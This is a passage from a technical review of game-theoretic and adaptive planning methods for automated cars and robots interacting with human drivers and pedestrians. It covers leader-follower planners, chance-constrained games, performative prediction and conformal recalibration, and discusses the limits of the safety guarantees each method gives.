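Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016), in *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*, treated such encounters as leader-follower play with the car in the lead. Their planner solves one problem inside another:

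choose u_R to maximize R_R(x, u_R, u_H*(u_R))

where u_H*(u_R) is the u_H that maximizes R_H(x, u_R, u_H)

Here x is the current state of both cars, u_R and u_H are the steering and acceleration that the automated car and the human choose over the planning period, and R_R and R_H are their rewards. The planner works out the human's best response to each plan the car could follow, then picks the plan that gives the car the highest reward given that response. The team estimated R_H with inverse reinforcement learning, which looks for the reward function under which people's observed driving would be close to optimal.

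In the example, if the car pushes in, the human's best response is to yield, and the car gets 2. If the car waits, she holds her speed and the car gets 0, so the planner pushes in. This behavior follows from the assumption that she will give way and doesn't have to be programmed. In simulations by Sadigh and colleagues, the car merged behind the human driver when the planner treated her as a moving obstacle. When the planner predicted her response, the car merged ahead and relied on her to brake. The planner also produced gentler tactics, such as reversing slightly at an intersection to get the other driver to go first.

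The original user study had eight participants, who saw the road from above. Its systematic analysis covered little more than whether they yielded. In *Towards Human-Centric Evaluation of Interaction-Aware Automated Vehicle Controllers*, Scarì, Siebinga and Zgonnikov (2025) gave the planner a harder test. Twenty people drove in a virtual-reality simulator where one car had to merge in front of or behind another. They believed they were always driving against another participant, but the other car was automated in half of the trials.

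The automated car drove much like a human in terms of who merged first, but participants spent significantly longer looking at it and reported feeling safe less often. One described it as "aggressive, reckless". There were 11 collisions with the automated car and three between humans. The difference was not statistically significant, but with so few collisions, a large increase in risk could easily have gone undetected. Scarì and colleagues had adjusted the planner's reward weights for their simulator, which had no rear-view mirrors, so the result may not apply to every version of the planner.

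Thirteen participants noticed that some cars drove differently. Seven of them said they became more cautious around those cars, but five said they took the initiative, for example by speeding up to get ahead. A planner that predicts a single best response would be wrong about one of these groups.

### Both drivers choose at once

Leader-follower planning assumes that the human adapts to the car's plan and never tries to change it. In simultaneous play, each driver has a policy γ that sets steering and acceleration according to where everyone is, and the planner looks for a Nash equilibrium. If J_i is the total cost to driver i, the equilibrium policies γ* satisfy

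J_i(γ_i*, others' γ*) ≤ J_i(γ_i, others' γ*)

for every driver i and every alternative policy γ_i. Finding such policies exactly for realistic cars takes far too long. Fridovich-Keil, Ratner and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient Iterative Linear-Quadratic Approximations for Nonlinear Multi-Player General-Sum Differential Games*, solve a series of easier games instead:

1. Guess a policy for every driver and simulate the paths that result.
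2. Near those paths, approximate the cars' motion with linear equations and the drivers' costs with quadratic ones.
3. Solve this simpler game exactly, which standard equations make possible.
4. Move every policy a small step towards the solution, and repeat until the paths stop changing.

For a simulated intersection with two cars and a pedestrian, the method found a solution in less than a quarter of a second on a 2017 laptop. In a test with real hardware, it updated its solution in under 50 milliseconds. But it isn't guaranteed to converge. Even when it converges, the policies are an equilibrium for the last approximation of the game and may not be one for the original game.

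The merge has two obvious equilibria. In one, the car pushes and the human yields; in the other, the car waits and the human holds her speed. A solver that updates one driver's best response at a time reaches whichever equilibrium matches its initial guess about whether she will yield. Fridovich-Keil and colleagues found a similar dependence in a simulation of three people changing places in a narrow hallway, where the solution varied with the solver's initial policies.

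### A short plan guided by a longer game

Accurate models of a car's motion are so expensive to compute that many planners look only about a second ahead, while a merge takes several seconds. Fisac, Bronstein and colleagues (2018), in *Hierarchical Game-Theoretic Planning for Autonomous Vehicles*, split the problem in two. Before the drive, a strategic planner solves a five-second game with simplified motion, in which the human can respond to the car at every half-second step. During the drive, a tactical planner uses accurate motion but looks only half a second ahead. It maximizes

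r(x⁰) + r(x¹) + … + r(xᴹ) + V(xᴹ)

where r is the car's reward at each step and V is the value of the longer game from the position that the short plan reaches. A plan that does well for half a second but leaves the car badly placed gets a low V.

In simulated highway tests, this planner overtook a human-driven car and merged in front of it, which the short-range planner alone failed to do when the autonomous car started from behind. One version first drove up close behind the human, predicting that she would change lanes to let it pass, and overtook in the other lane if she didn't. Fisac and colleagues counted merging in front as success and rewarded the autonomous car for being ahead, so these results show that the planner is effective at overtaking, but not that it is considerate of other drivers.

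They also tested a planner that treats the human as a pure follower, by adding the part of Sadigh's method that estimates how each small change in the car's path alters the human's best response. In the harder merge, the car then tried to move over before it had passed the human, and the two collided. The simulated human looked only half a second ahead, so she did not make room as early as the planner predicted. In another test, a follower-based planner with a two-second range met a driver who kept to a slow, constant speed. It repeatedly predicted that she would accelerate and had to brake abruptly.

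### Drivers who think only a step or two ahead

Economists use level-k reasoning to describe people who think through only a few rounds of "what will they do if I do this?". A level-0 driver ignores everyone else. A level-1 driver plays a best response to a level-0 driver, a level-2 driver to a level-1 driver, and so on:

π_k = best response to π_(k−1)

Suppose a level-0 human holds her speed and a level-0 car merges as if the lane were empty. A level-1 car then waits, because it predicts that she will hold her speed. A level-1 human yields, because she expects the car to merge, so a level-2 car merges. The recommended action keeps changing as the level rises, and the planner has to estimate the human's level from how she drives.

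A wrong estimate of the other driver's level can be dangerous. If a level-2 human meets a level-2 car, each expects the other to be at level 1 and yield. She holds her speed, the car pushes in, and they crash, even though both reasoned correctly from what they believed about the other.

### Drivers who care about each other

Social value orientation is a measure from psychology of how much weight a person gives to someone else's payoff compared with their own. *Interaction-aware Decision-making for Automated Vehicles using Social Value Orientation* (2022) writes it as an angle φ:

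total payoff = cos(φ) × own payoff + sin(φ) × other's payoff

At 0° a driver is purely selfish, at 45° both payoffs count equally, and at 90° only the other driver's payoff counts. Wilko Schwarting and colleagues introduced this angle to game-theoretic driving models in 2019. According to *RACE-SM* (2024), they used it both to control the car and to estimate human drivers' intentions.

In the example, a selfish car pushes in to gain 2 seconds. A car at 45° waits, because its gain would be smaller than the 3 seconds the human would lose. The car's choice changes at about 34°, where tan(φ) = 2/3.

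Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2018), in *Courteous Autonomous Cars*, use a different formula, which penalizes the car only for making the human worse off than she would otherwise have been:

car's cost = selfish cost + λ × max(0, human's cost − her cost in the comparison case)

The comparison case could be a road without the car, a car that does everything it can to help the human driver, or a car that carries on as before. When a simulated human driver tried to turn right ahead of the car, which was going straight, the car slowed down for her under the first two comparisons and went first under the third.

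In simulated lane changes, a selfish car squeezed in and made the human driver brake. With a larger λ, the car left a bigger gap, and if the human was going fast enough, it merged behind her. A driver who learned this could speed up whenever she saw a courteous car signalling. The formula measures how much the car inconveniences her, but it doesn't account for inconvenience she deliberately creates.

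In *Socially-Compatible Behavior Design of Autonomous Vehicles with Verification on Real Human Data*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2020) combined selfishness and courtesy with a third aim, making the other driver's response easy to predict. They tested each aim separately for a simulated car entering a roundabout, with a simulated follower that knew the car's plan.

| The car's only aim | Average distance between the cars | Average time to resolve the encounter |
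|---|---|---|
| Its own reward | 8.74 m | 4.63 s |
| Courtesy | 10.26 m | 4.38 s |
| A predictable response | 5.74 m | 5.24 s |

The car that aimed for predictability got closest to the other car and took longest. It sometimes slowed down to block the other driver, which left her with fewer options. Chance constraints have the same problem, because a planner can reduce its uncertainty about a driver by blocking her. The margin calculated from the prediction error would then shrink even though she was no safer.

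### Planning for several intentions

A contingency game keeps several possible intentions open. The planner chooses one plan for the next moment, which has to suit all of them, and a separate continuation for each:

choose u and v_1, v_2, … to maximize the sum over intentions θ of p(θ) × R(u, v_θ, h_θ)

Here u is the shared beginning of the car's plan, v_θ is how the car continues if the human's intention turns out to be θ, p(θ) is the probability of that intention, and h_θ is the human's equilibrium behaviour if she has it.

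Suppose there is a 10% chance that the human hasn't noticed the car and will hold her speed whatever it does. Pushing in is now worth 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 50 = −3.2 on average, while waiting is still worth 0. The car could also edge towards the lane marking, losing half a second, to see whether she eases off. If she does, it merges ahead, and otherwise it falls back. This plan is worth 0.9 × 1.5 − 0.1 × 0.5 = 1.3 on average, so it is the best of the three.

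| Model | What the planner expects of the human | What the car does |
|---|---|---|
| Leader-follower | She yields if the car pushes | Pushes in |
| Simultaneous play, starting from current speeds | She holds her speed | Waits |
| Level 1 | She holds her speed | Waits |
| Level 2 | She yields | Pushes in |
| Social value orientation of 45° | She would yield, but her loss counts | Waits |
| Contingency game | She probably yields | Edges over, then decides |

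Edging over works well if the human driver is either attentive or distracted, but a strategic driver can pretend to be distracted. If she holds her speed while the car edges over, the car falls back and she avoids losing 3 seconds. Edging over would still be worthwhile for the car as long as more than a quarter of drivers yielded, so it could keep losing time to bluffers for a long while. Bluffing would delay the car rather than cause crashes, because the car falls back whenever the other driver doesn't yield.

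### A chance constraint inside the game

None of these models by itself limits the probability of harm. Ren, Salizzoni and colleagues (2025), in *Chance-constrained Linear Quadratic Gaussian Games for Multi-robot Interaction under Uncertainty*, add such a limit to simultaneous play. Everyone's positions and speeds, x, change from one moment to the next according to

x_(t+1) = A x_t + B¹ u¹_t + B² u²_t + … + w_t

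The matrix A describes how the cars move without control inputs, each u is one player's steering and acceleration, and w is a random disturbance with a Gaussian distribution. Each player minimizes its own expected cost, such as its final distance from its goal and the effort of getting there. All players must stay in their lanes, obey speed limits and keep their distance from one another with probability at least 1 − ε.

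The probability here covers only w, whereas in an ordinary chance-constrained planner it covers everything the other drivers might do. The planner computes the policies that determine the other drivers' choices, and it assumes that the distribution of w doesn't depend on those policies. If that assumption is right, the probability stays valid when the car's policy changes, because the planner has already calculated how the other drivers respond.

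The solution is a generalised Nash equilibrium. Unlike in an ordinary Nash equilibrium, the players share constraints, so what one player may do depends on what the others do. No player can do better by switching alone to another policy that still satisfies the constraints. In the merge, a shared limit on close passes rules out the cell in which the car pushes in and the human holds her speed. Once the car has pushed in, her only option in the model is to yield. A real driver isn't bound by the designer's ε and can hold her speed anyway.

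Ren and colleagues first replace each chance constraint with a distance margin based on the quantile formula for Gaussian errors. They then find the equilibrium by putting a price on each margin:

1. Start with a guess at the prices.
2. Compute the equilibrium in which every player pays these prices on top of its own costs.
3. Simulate the resulting paths without random disturbance. Raise the price of every margin the players break, and lower the price wherever they have room to spare.
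4. Repeat, and use the average of the prices to compute the final policies.

Ren and colleagues prove that this procedure converges to the equilibrium, with the remaining error shrinking in proportion to the number of rounds. The guarantee holds only in the limit, so there is no proof that a planner satisfies the chance constraint if it stops after a fixed number of rounds. The proof also relies on a technical assumption, which holds if each player can satisfy all the constraints with room to spare, whatever the others do. They say this condition seems too strong for their setting, and it fails if another driver is determined to hit the car.

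They tested the method on three simulated cars meeting at an intersection, with ε set to 5%. They compared it with a planner that controls one car and treats the other two as moving obstacles.

| | Game planner | Single-car planner |
|---|---|---|
| Time until all cars reached their goals | 4.8 s | 9.6 s |
| Total cost | 105.4 | 125.4 |
| Collisions in 100 runs | 2 | 0 |
| Computing time | 3.61 s, before setting off | 1.33 s for every 0.2 s of driving |

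The game planner halved the travel time and kept collisions below the tolerance. But it controlled all three cars, while the planner it was compared with controlled only one and the other two kept to their planned routes, so some of the time saved came from controlling the other two cars. Another 50 runs with small wheeled robots produced no collisions, though this is compatible with a true collision rate of nearly 6%.

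Every car and robot followed the policy the game planner had computed for it. Ren and colleagues acknowledge that their method is a central planner, which needs full knowledge of every player's costs and motion. Central planning is reasonable for a warehouse with one operator, but the results don't show what happens when the other players are drivers who have never seen the policies assigned to them.

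### When other drivers depart from the equilibrium

Let δ be the probability that at least one other driver departs from the computed policy during a trip. Then

P(unsafe) ≤ ε + δ

because at worst every departure ends in an unsafe outcome. With ε at 1% and δ at 3%, the limit is 4%. To find δ, the designer has to observe how often people depart from the equilibrium around this particular car, and that can change as they get to know it. The game model thus doesn't remove the policy-dependent distribution. It explains part of people's behaviour and leaves a remainder that may still respond to the car's policy, so the model helps if the remainder is small or at least stable.

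One reason for departures is that a game can have several equilibria. Suppose the planner selects the equilibrium in which the car pushes and the human yields, but the human is used to merging cars waiting for her. Each follows an equilibrium policy, yet they end up in the cell where both lose 50. Ren and colleagues' method narrows the choice by using the same multiplier for all players on each constraint, but a human driver cannot know that the planner did this. Right-of-way rules are more useful because both sides can know them, though few drivers in the New York simulator mentioned the rule about yielding to the right.

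Driving policies trained by self-play have the same difficulty. In self-play, copies of a policy drive among one another in a simulator, and reinforcement learning changes the policy to earn more reward. The copies can settle on a convention, such as the merging car always going first, and so rarely crash. Another training run could settle on the opposite convention and be just as safe. A collision rate measured among copies is therefore weak evidence of how the policy will do among people, who learned their conventions elsewhere. Developers can train with copies that have different rewards, which exposes the policy to more kinds of driver, but they still have to choose the mix of rewards.

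The planner can also be wrong about what the other driver wants. Wang and colleagues estimate each driver's preferences during the encounter by giving more weight to preferences that would explain her recent movements. On 219 recorded encounters at American and German roundabouts, this made the planned driving significantly more like the human driving. Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues (2018), in *Planning for cars that coordinate with people*, have the car test people, for instance by inching forward at an intersection to see whether it can go. This worked much better than passive observation. Both methods assume that a driver's movements reflect her true preferences, which is reasonable if she doesn't know that the car is drawing conclusions from them.

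Emergency braking makes the assumed payoffs wrong in a more basic way. In the merge table, the human loses 50 if the car pushes and she holds her speed. But an automated car will normally brake and drop back when it sees her holding her speed. If she knows this, she can expect a payoff of about 0 for holding and −3 for yielding, so her best response to a push is to hold, and the car loses time by trying. She is then the one who has committed to a course, although the planner's equations treat the car as the leader. Making the brakes more reliable without updating the human's payoffs therefore makes the planner's predictions worse.

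People don't always choose their best response either. Fisac, Wang and their colleagues allow for this with a formula in which better actions are more likely but not certain:

P(action) is proportional to exp(β × payoff)

A driver with a large β nearly always picks the best action, and one with a β of zero picks at random. In the merge, the human holds her speed against a push 0.9% of the time when β is 0.1 and 8.7% of the time when β is 0.05. A planner with a 1% tolerance would allow the push in the first case and forbid it in the second, even though her preferences are the same. Fisac's simulated car was similarly sensitive to β, overtaking the human when β was 1 and staying behind her when it was below 0.3. Designers have to estimate β from recordings, so they again face the problem that the recordings come from an earlier policy.

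The formula also treats mistakes as random. Drivers who have learned that the car gives way will hold their speed much more often than β implies, and they will do so specifically when it benefits them.

The driving experiment in which participants yielded less over 36 meetings tested the leader-follower model. In *Towards Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* (Sagheb, Mun and colleagues, 2022), the planner counted a collision as a loss of 10 for the car and 100 for the human. These values made it reasonable to predict that people would yield, but the planner's model of them did not change as they learned.

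In the 2025 framework of Sagheb and colleagues, a person's strategy changes in response to what the robot does. They show that the planners of Sadigh, Fisac and Schwarting are simplified versions of this framework. Robots using the framework or approximations of it kept influencing people over repeated interactions better than robots using earlier methods, both in a new study with 20 drivers and in a drone study with 11 people, first reported in 2022. This is evidence that modelling people's learning helps. But the framework maximizes the robot's long-term reward without limiting the probability of harm, and it can be solved exactly only for small problems.

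Drivers also need time to learn the car's policy. In an experiment in *When Should a Leader Act Suboptimally?* (2023), people repeatedly decided whether to turn in front of an automated car that stopped with a fixed probability, and estimated that probability before each encounter. If a car gives way in 90% of merges, 59% of the drivers who have met it five times have only seen it give way. They could reasonably conclude that it always does, and hold their speed when it pushes in. The equilibrium calculation assumes that drivers already know how often the car gives way.

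## Recalibrating the guarantee as others adapt

Game-theoretic planners need a theory of what drivers want and how they learn, but a manufacturer can instead measure how people respond to its car. It puts the car on the road, records how people behave around it, recalculates the safety margin from those recordings, and repeats until the margin and the behaviour stop changing. The recordings then show how people respond to the policy the car will use, and the policy fits that behaviour. This works only if the changes shrink from one round to the next.

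### The cut-in example, round by round

In the invented cut-in example, the car could handle gaps down to 2.14 seconds, but the mean gap fell by 0.6 seconds once drivers had learned that the car yields. To restore the certified 1% risk, the car has to handle gaps down to 1.54 seconds, perhaps by driving more slowly or braking earlier. Drivers may then notice that it yields to tighter cut-ins and shorten their gaps again.

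Suppose others shorten the mean gap by s seconds for each second the car lowers its limit. The first recalibration lowers the limit by 0.6 seconds, the second by 0.6 × s, the third by 0.6 × s², and so on. If s is less than 1, these steps add up to 0.6/(1 − s) seconds.

| Recalibrations so far | Shortest gap handled, s = 0.5 | Risk once drivers adapt | Shortest gap handled, s = 1 | Risk once drivers adapt |
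|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.14 s | 5.8% | 2.14 s | 5.8% |
| 1 | 1.54 s | 2.6% | 1.54 s | 5.8% |
| 2 | 1.24 s | 1.6% | 0.94 s | 5.8% |
| 3 | 1.09 s | 1.3% | 0.34 s | 5.8% |
| 4 | 1.01 s | 1.1% | below zero | – |

With s = 0.5, the limit settles near 0.94 seconds and the risk returns to 1%. With s = 1, each recalibration lowers the limit by another 0.6 seconds, and by the fourth it has reached zero. At that limit, the other vehicle pulls into the space the car already occupies, and the car cannot avoid it.

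Even in the better case, the risk is above 1% in every round, because the manufacturer always calibrates on behaviour from before its latest change. The limit also has to settle at a value the car can physically handle. With s = 0.8, the steps shrink but add up to 3 seconds, more than the 2.14 seconds available. The limit stays above zero only if s is below about 0.72, and a real car would run out of braking distance before the limit reached zero.

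### When retraining settles

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) studies this process in general. A prediction is performative if it influences the outcome it is about. For example, a bank that expects a borrower to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. Companies usually deal with the resulting shifts in behaviour by retraining the model on fresh data. A model is performatively stable if retraining it on the behaviour it causes gives back the same model.

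Let s be the sensitivity of the behaviour, meaning the furthest its distribution moves for each unit of change in the model. Perdomo and colleagues measure that movement with the earth mover's distance, the average distance over which probability has to shift to turn one distribution into the other. Retraining converges to a single stable model if

s < γ/β

γ and β describe the loss function, which scores the model's errors. γ is its minimum curvature, so when γ is large, the loss rises quickly as the model moves away from the best fit to the data. β is the most the slope of the loss can change when the model or the data change by one unit. Each retraining multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most sβ/γ. If the model is an average fitted by least squares, γ and β are equal and the condition becomes s < 1, as in the cut-in example. The condition is tight, since for any s at or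 above γ/β there are cases in which retraining never settles.

The team tested this on credit records from 18,357 people. Simulated applicants changed three of their ten recorded features, such as the number of open credit lines, to look less likely to default. The bank's classifier settled after a few rounds of retraining if applicants could change these features only a little, but never settled if they could change them a lot.

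A stable model need not be the best one. Perdomo and colleagues illustrate this with a coin whose bias depends partly on the forecast. If the chance of heads is 70% plus a fifth of the amount by which the forecast exceeds 50%, retraining settles on a forecast of 75%, which matches the true chance. A forecast of 83% has a lower average squared error, even though the true chance is then only 77%, because it makes the outcome more predictable. A safety guarantee needs the stable forecast because the probability the guarantee states has to be true.

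The best model is the one a leader would choose in leader-follower play, after working out how everyone will respond. Recalibration doesn't search for that model, because each round treats the latest behaviour as fixed. In the cut-in example, the manufacturer could end up with a car that handles gaps of 0.94 seconds and never discover that a firmer car would have kept the mean gap near 4 seconds.

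The framework also assumes that a given model always leads to the same behaviour. Since drivers need time to learn, the manufacturer has to wait in each round until they have finished, or it will calibrate on a response that is still growing.

### An allowance for the next response

Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues avoid the lag in the cut-in table by allowing for the next response before it happens. Their car starts with a radius around the pedestrian's predicted path that is large enough to be safe. After each round, the new radius is

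r_new = q + κ × |r_new − r_old|

Here q is the quantile of the prediction errors measured under the current policy. The second term allows for how far the policy change could move the pedestrian. The feedback gain κ is how much the car's policy changes per unit change in the radius, multiplied by how far the pedestrian's path can move per unit change in the policy.

The new radius appears on both sides because the next policy depends on it. If κ is below 1, the equation has a simple solution:

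- r_new = (q + κ × r_old)/(1 + κ) if q is no larger than the old radius
- r_new = (q − κ × r_old)/(1 − κ) if q is larger

With κ = 0.2, an old radius of 2 metres and a measured quantile of 1 metre, the new radius is 1.17 metres. The extra 0.17 metres covers the pedestrian's response to a car that now comes 0.83 metres closer.

In each round, including the early ones, the chance constraint then holds with a chosen confidence (95% in the tests), as long as the planner finds a plan. The confidence is below 100% because any one calibration set may be unrepresentative. It also applies to each round separately. Over 20 rounds, the 5% chances of a bad set could add up to 100%, so a team that wants every round to be safe needs a higher confidence level for each one.

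The same formula would work in the cut-in example with s = 0.5 if the manufacturer started from the cautious end, with a limit of zero and a car ready for any gap. With κ = 0.5, the limit would rise to 0.31 seconds, then 0.52 and 0.66, and approach 0.94, with the risk below 1% throughout. But this assumes that drivers leave longer gaps again as the car becomes less accommodating. A car ready for any gap might also barely move in heavy traffic, so the starting point could be the hardest to achieve.

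Convergence requires a smaller gain than safety does. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues prove that the radius approaches its final value if κ is below 1/3 and the measurement errors vanish. A round in which the radius has to grow can multiply its distance from the final value by 2κ/(1 − κ), which is below 1 only if κ is below 1/3. In rounds where the radius shrinks, the factor is at most 2κ/(1 + κ), which is below 1 for any κ below 1. A car that starts with a large radius and keeps reducing it can therefore settle even if κ is above 1/3. Any remaining measurement errors can add up over the rounds to as much as 1/(1 − 3κ) times their size, which is 2.5 times for κ = 0.2 and 10 times for κ = 0.3.

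The main difficulty is finding κ. The theoretical formula for the pedestrian's sensitivity grows exponentially with the length of the trip and soon becomes too large to be useful. The proposed alternative is to try several radii and use the steepest response observed. This is easy in a simulator, but on real roads people would need time to get used to each radius. If the manufacturer underestimates κ, the allowance is too small and the guarantee may fail.

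### A simulated pedestrian and simulated drones

In the simulation of a car and a pedestrian, a single calibration had left almost every walk outside the predicted tube. The new method kept both tube coverage and actual safety at the 90% target throughout, and the tube's radius shrank and settled near 0.78. With only one calibration, the radius was smaller and the car reached its goal more efficiently, but the guarantee was not valid.

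Recalibrating without the allowance also failed at first. Coverage of the tube fell to nearly zero in the early rounds and recovered once the radius stabilised. This was probably because the first round used a very large radius, which kept the car so far away that the pedestrian hardly reacted and the measured errors were small. The next radius was therefore small, which brought the car close enough to make the pedestrian veer away. Near-zero coverage again means that the prediction was nearly always wrong, not that the car hit nearly everyone.

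In the six-drone simulation, the radius that the test drone used shrank from 8 metres to 3.82 after one round and to 1.02 by the fifth, while coverage of the tubes stayed above 90%. The drone's score for progress towards its goal rose from about 1.6 to 2.68, higher than with any of the three simpler methods. The simulation used a κ of 0.6, well above 1/3, so the convergence proof did not apply. The radius still settled, as expected when it starts large and mostly shrinks.

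No drone collided under any of the four methods, so the drone test shows that the new method saved time, but not that it prevented any collisions. Each round had only 100 test flights, and 100 flights without a collision are compatible with a collision rate of up to about 3%.

### Recalibrating without an allowance

Binny and Dixit recalibrate repeatedly instead of bounding the response in advance. In each round, their vehicles drive 250 simulated trips, recalculate their margins, and mix the new margin with a little of the old one to avoid sudden changes. In the test with three vehicles, the mix was 90% new and 10% old. They prove that this kind of repeated calibration converges if the product of two sensitivities is below 1: how much the margins change when behaviour changes, and how much behaviour changes when the margins do. The safety guarantee applies only once the process has converged.

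All three vehicles recalculated their margins in every round, with the same 10% tolerance as in the single-calibration test. In one of the two versions, they also retrained the software that predicts where the other vehicles will go.

| Round | Outside the regions, margins only | Collisions | Outside the regions, predictor retrained too | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40.9% | 2.0% | 71.3% | 5.8% |
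| 2 | 9.8% | 1.5% | 26.8% | 0.3% |
| 3 | 11.9% | 2.3% | 12.3% | 0% |
| 4 | 11.0% | 1.0% | 7.1% | 0% |

Retraining the predictor worked better in the end. Vehicles that did so reached their goals without a collision in 97% of runs. Those that only recalculated margins did so in 87.5%, slightly less than the 88.5% for vehicles that had calibrated once, and they strayed further from their intended paths. Their final 11% was also still slightly above the tolerance.

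The team stopped the process after four rounds, when the margins changed by less than a set amount. When they ran the margins-only version longer, the margins started swinging back and forth, especially with less smoothing. A small change between two rounds therefore doesn't prove that the process has settled. A manufacturer would have to keep recording for several more rounds, and each could take months on real roads.

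If a team can find a trustworthy upper limit for κ, the allowance gives protection starting in the first round. Without such a limit, the team can still recalibrate and see whether the changes shrink, but it should treat every early guarantee as provisional.

### Best responses can jump

All of these convergence results assume that a small change in policy causes a small change in behaviour. *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning* (2025), a survey, points out that performative prediction makes smoothness assumptions instead of specifying what people want, as other models of strategic behaviour do. The assumption suits reactive agents. For example, the simulated pedestrian veers away at a speed of 1/(1 + d²) when the car is at distance d, so the pedestrian's speed changes gradually as the car approaches.

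A strategic agent's best response can change abruptly. In the merge example from the driving models, suppose the car pushes in with probability p and otherwise waits. The human driver expects to lose 1 + 2p seconds if she yields and 50p if she holds her speed. Holding is better if p is below 1/48, or about 2.1%. If the manufacturer lowers p from 3% to 2%, every driver with these payoffs switches from yielding to holding. Trials at 10%, 5% and 3% would have shown no response, so an estimate of κ based on them would be zero.

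Jumps can also keep retraining from ever settling. Perdomo and colleagues describe a model predicting a number that becomes 0 if the prediction is at least one half and 1 if it is lower. Retraining on the latest outcome makes the predictions alternate between 1 and 0 forever. Something similar could happen with following distances. If a long gap attracts cut-ins, retraining on those recordings would shorten it. Nobody cuts into the short gap, so a long, comfortable gap would look fine again in the next recordings.

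A crowd of strategic drivers may still respond smoothly, because they don't all switch at the same point. Suppose each driver shortens her gap by one second when the car's limit falls below her personal threshold. If the thresholds follow a Gaussian with a standard deviation of half a second, the mean gap falls by at most 0.8 seconds for each second the limit falls. To keep that slope below 1/3, the thresholds would need a standard deviation of about 1.2 seconds. Gradual costs also help smooth the response. For the simulated loan applicants, who were strategic too, the cost of changing a feature rose with the square of the change, so their best response was proportional to the classifier's weights.

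The assumption is therefore most doubtful when a few agents matter a lot, or when many agents have the same information and payoffs. A widely shared video showing that a car always stops could change thousands of thresholds at once.

### An average that holds whatever others do

Another approach makes no assumption about how others respond. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, adjust the predicted region after every single outcome. The method keeps a working tolerance e, which starts at ε and changes by the rule

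e_next = e + η × (ε − miss)

where "miss" is 1 if the outcome fell outside the region and 0 if it fell inside, and η is a small step size. A lower working tolerance gives a larger region. With ε = 0.1 and η = 0.005, each miss lowers it by 0.0045 and each hit raises it by 0.0005.

The proof is short. If e falls below zero, the region includes every possible outcome and the next prediction cannot miss, so e rises again. If e exceeds 1, the region is empty and the next prediction must miss, so e falls. Since e can never move far outside the range from 0 to 1, misses and hits have to balance in the long run. After T predictions, the share of misses differs from ε by at most

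(max(e₁, 1 − e₁) + η)/(T × η)

where e₁ is the starting value. With the numbers above this is 181/T. After 1,000 predictions the share of misses could still be 28% instead of 10%, and it takes 18,100 predictions to guarantee that it is within one percentage point.

Gibbs and Candès tested the method on forecasts of how much share prices would vary from day to day. For four stocks, a method with a fixed tolerance strayed far from its 90% target, for example on Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis. The adaptive method stayed within the range that chance alone would produce. They showed these four because the fixed method clearly failed on them, but the adaptive method did well on all 12 stocks they examined. The market was not responding to their forecasts, so this tested changing conditions rather than strategic behaviour.

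The proof holds for any sequence of outcomes, so it covers strategic and even adversarial agents. But it limits only the average miss rate, and an opponent can choose when the misses happen. Suppose he behaves exactly as predicted 900 times in a row. The working tolerance climbs from 0.1 to 0.55, and the region shrinks until it would contain only 45% of recent errors. He then does something outside the region 100 times in a row, which brings the tolerance back to 0.1. The average miss rate is exactly 10%, but the misses all come together, starting when the car's margins are smallest. He can then repeat the cycle.

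Ordinary drivers are unlikely to coordinate like this, but the misses they cause could still cluster in rush hour, when cutting in saves the most time and a car may have the least room to recover. The average miss rate would then understate the danger in the evening rush, because it includes quiet nights with few misses.

*Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes coverage averaged over the data stream as weaker than the usual guarantee. Gonzales, Mizuta and colleagues (2026) argue in *Safe Probabilistic Planning for Human-Robot Interaction using Conformal Risk Control* that robots around people need a guarantee at each time step.

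The guarantee on the average can also be loose over short periods. *Safety-Critical Control with Uncertainty Quantification using Adaptive Conformal Prediction* (Zhou, Zhang and Luo, 2024) uses the method in a robot's controller and derives a lower limit on the robot's average safety over the steps it plans ahead. With a tolerance of 0.1, a step size of 0.05 and a ten-step plan, this limit is only 60%.

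Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *When Environments Shift*, aim for safety on each trip instead. They assume behaviour varies with something the car can observe, such as traffic density. A generative model produces artificial recordings for the current density, and the planner adds a margin for the model's errors. This could handle a change from quiet to crowded streets. It would be harder to apply to drivers who are learning to exploit the car, because the car's sensors can't measure how well those drivers know its policy.

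### Regret and policy regret

Online learning, the study of algorithms that improve as they act, offers a similar performance guarantee. An algorithm's regret is the difference between its total loss and the total loss of the best single action in hindsight. Low-regret algorithms make the average regret per round shrink towards zero for any sequence of losses. However, this comparison takes other agents' behaviour as fixed, so low regret does not necessarily protect against strategic agents.

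In the merge example, suppose drivers have learned that the car always waits, so they always hold their speed. The car gets 0 each time. It would have lost 50 by pushing in against these drivers, so waiting was the best action and the car has no regret by the ordinary measure. But if it had pushed in from the beginning and drivers had learned to yield, it would have gained 2 seconds per merge. After 1,000 merges, it is 2,000 seconds worse off than it would have been, less whatever it would have lost while teaching the drivers.

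Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, therefore proposed policy regret. It compares the algorithm's loss with what it would have lost had it followed another course from the start and the opponent had responded to that course. They also note that an algorithm can achieve low ordinary regret by provoking the opponent into making every action equally bad. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) likewise states that ordinary regret has no natural interpretation when the opponent adapts.

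No algorithm can guarantee low policy regret against every opponent. Arora and colleagues prove this with an opponent who reacts only to the algorithm's first move. The opponent picks an action that the algorithm has some probability p of choosing first. If the algorithm chooses it, the opponent imposes a loss of 1 in every later round, whatever the algorithm does, and otherwise a loss of 0. The expected policy regret grows in proportion to p times the number of rounds, while ordinary regret stays at zero. On the road, the equivalent would be drivers who judge a car by its first day and never revise that judgment.

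A guarantee is possible if the opponent remembers only the last m rounds. The algorithm repeats one action for a block of more than m rounds, records the average loss, and then considers switching. At most the first m rounds of each block reflect the opponent's reaction to earlier actions, so the rest show the effect of the current action. This slows learning. With a fixed set of actions, total policy regret over T rounds grows roughly as T^(2/3), compared with √T for ordinary regret. Over a million rounds, ignoring constants, that is 10,000 instead of 1,000. Later work still needs some restriction on the opponent, and *Compliance Moral Hazard and the Backfiring Mandate* (2026) adds one before proving its bound.

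For a car manufacturer, the blocks would have to last longer than drivers' memories. If people take three months to forget how a car used to behave, each version of its policy has to stay on the road longer than that, and comparing four versions takes more than a year. A low average loss would not make the trial safe, because crashes could happen while drivers are still learning.

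## Guarantees that assume the worst or assign blame

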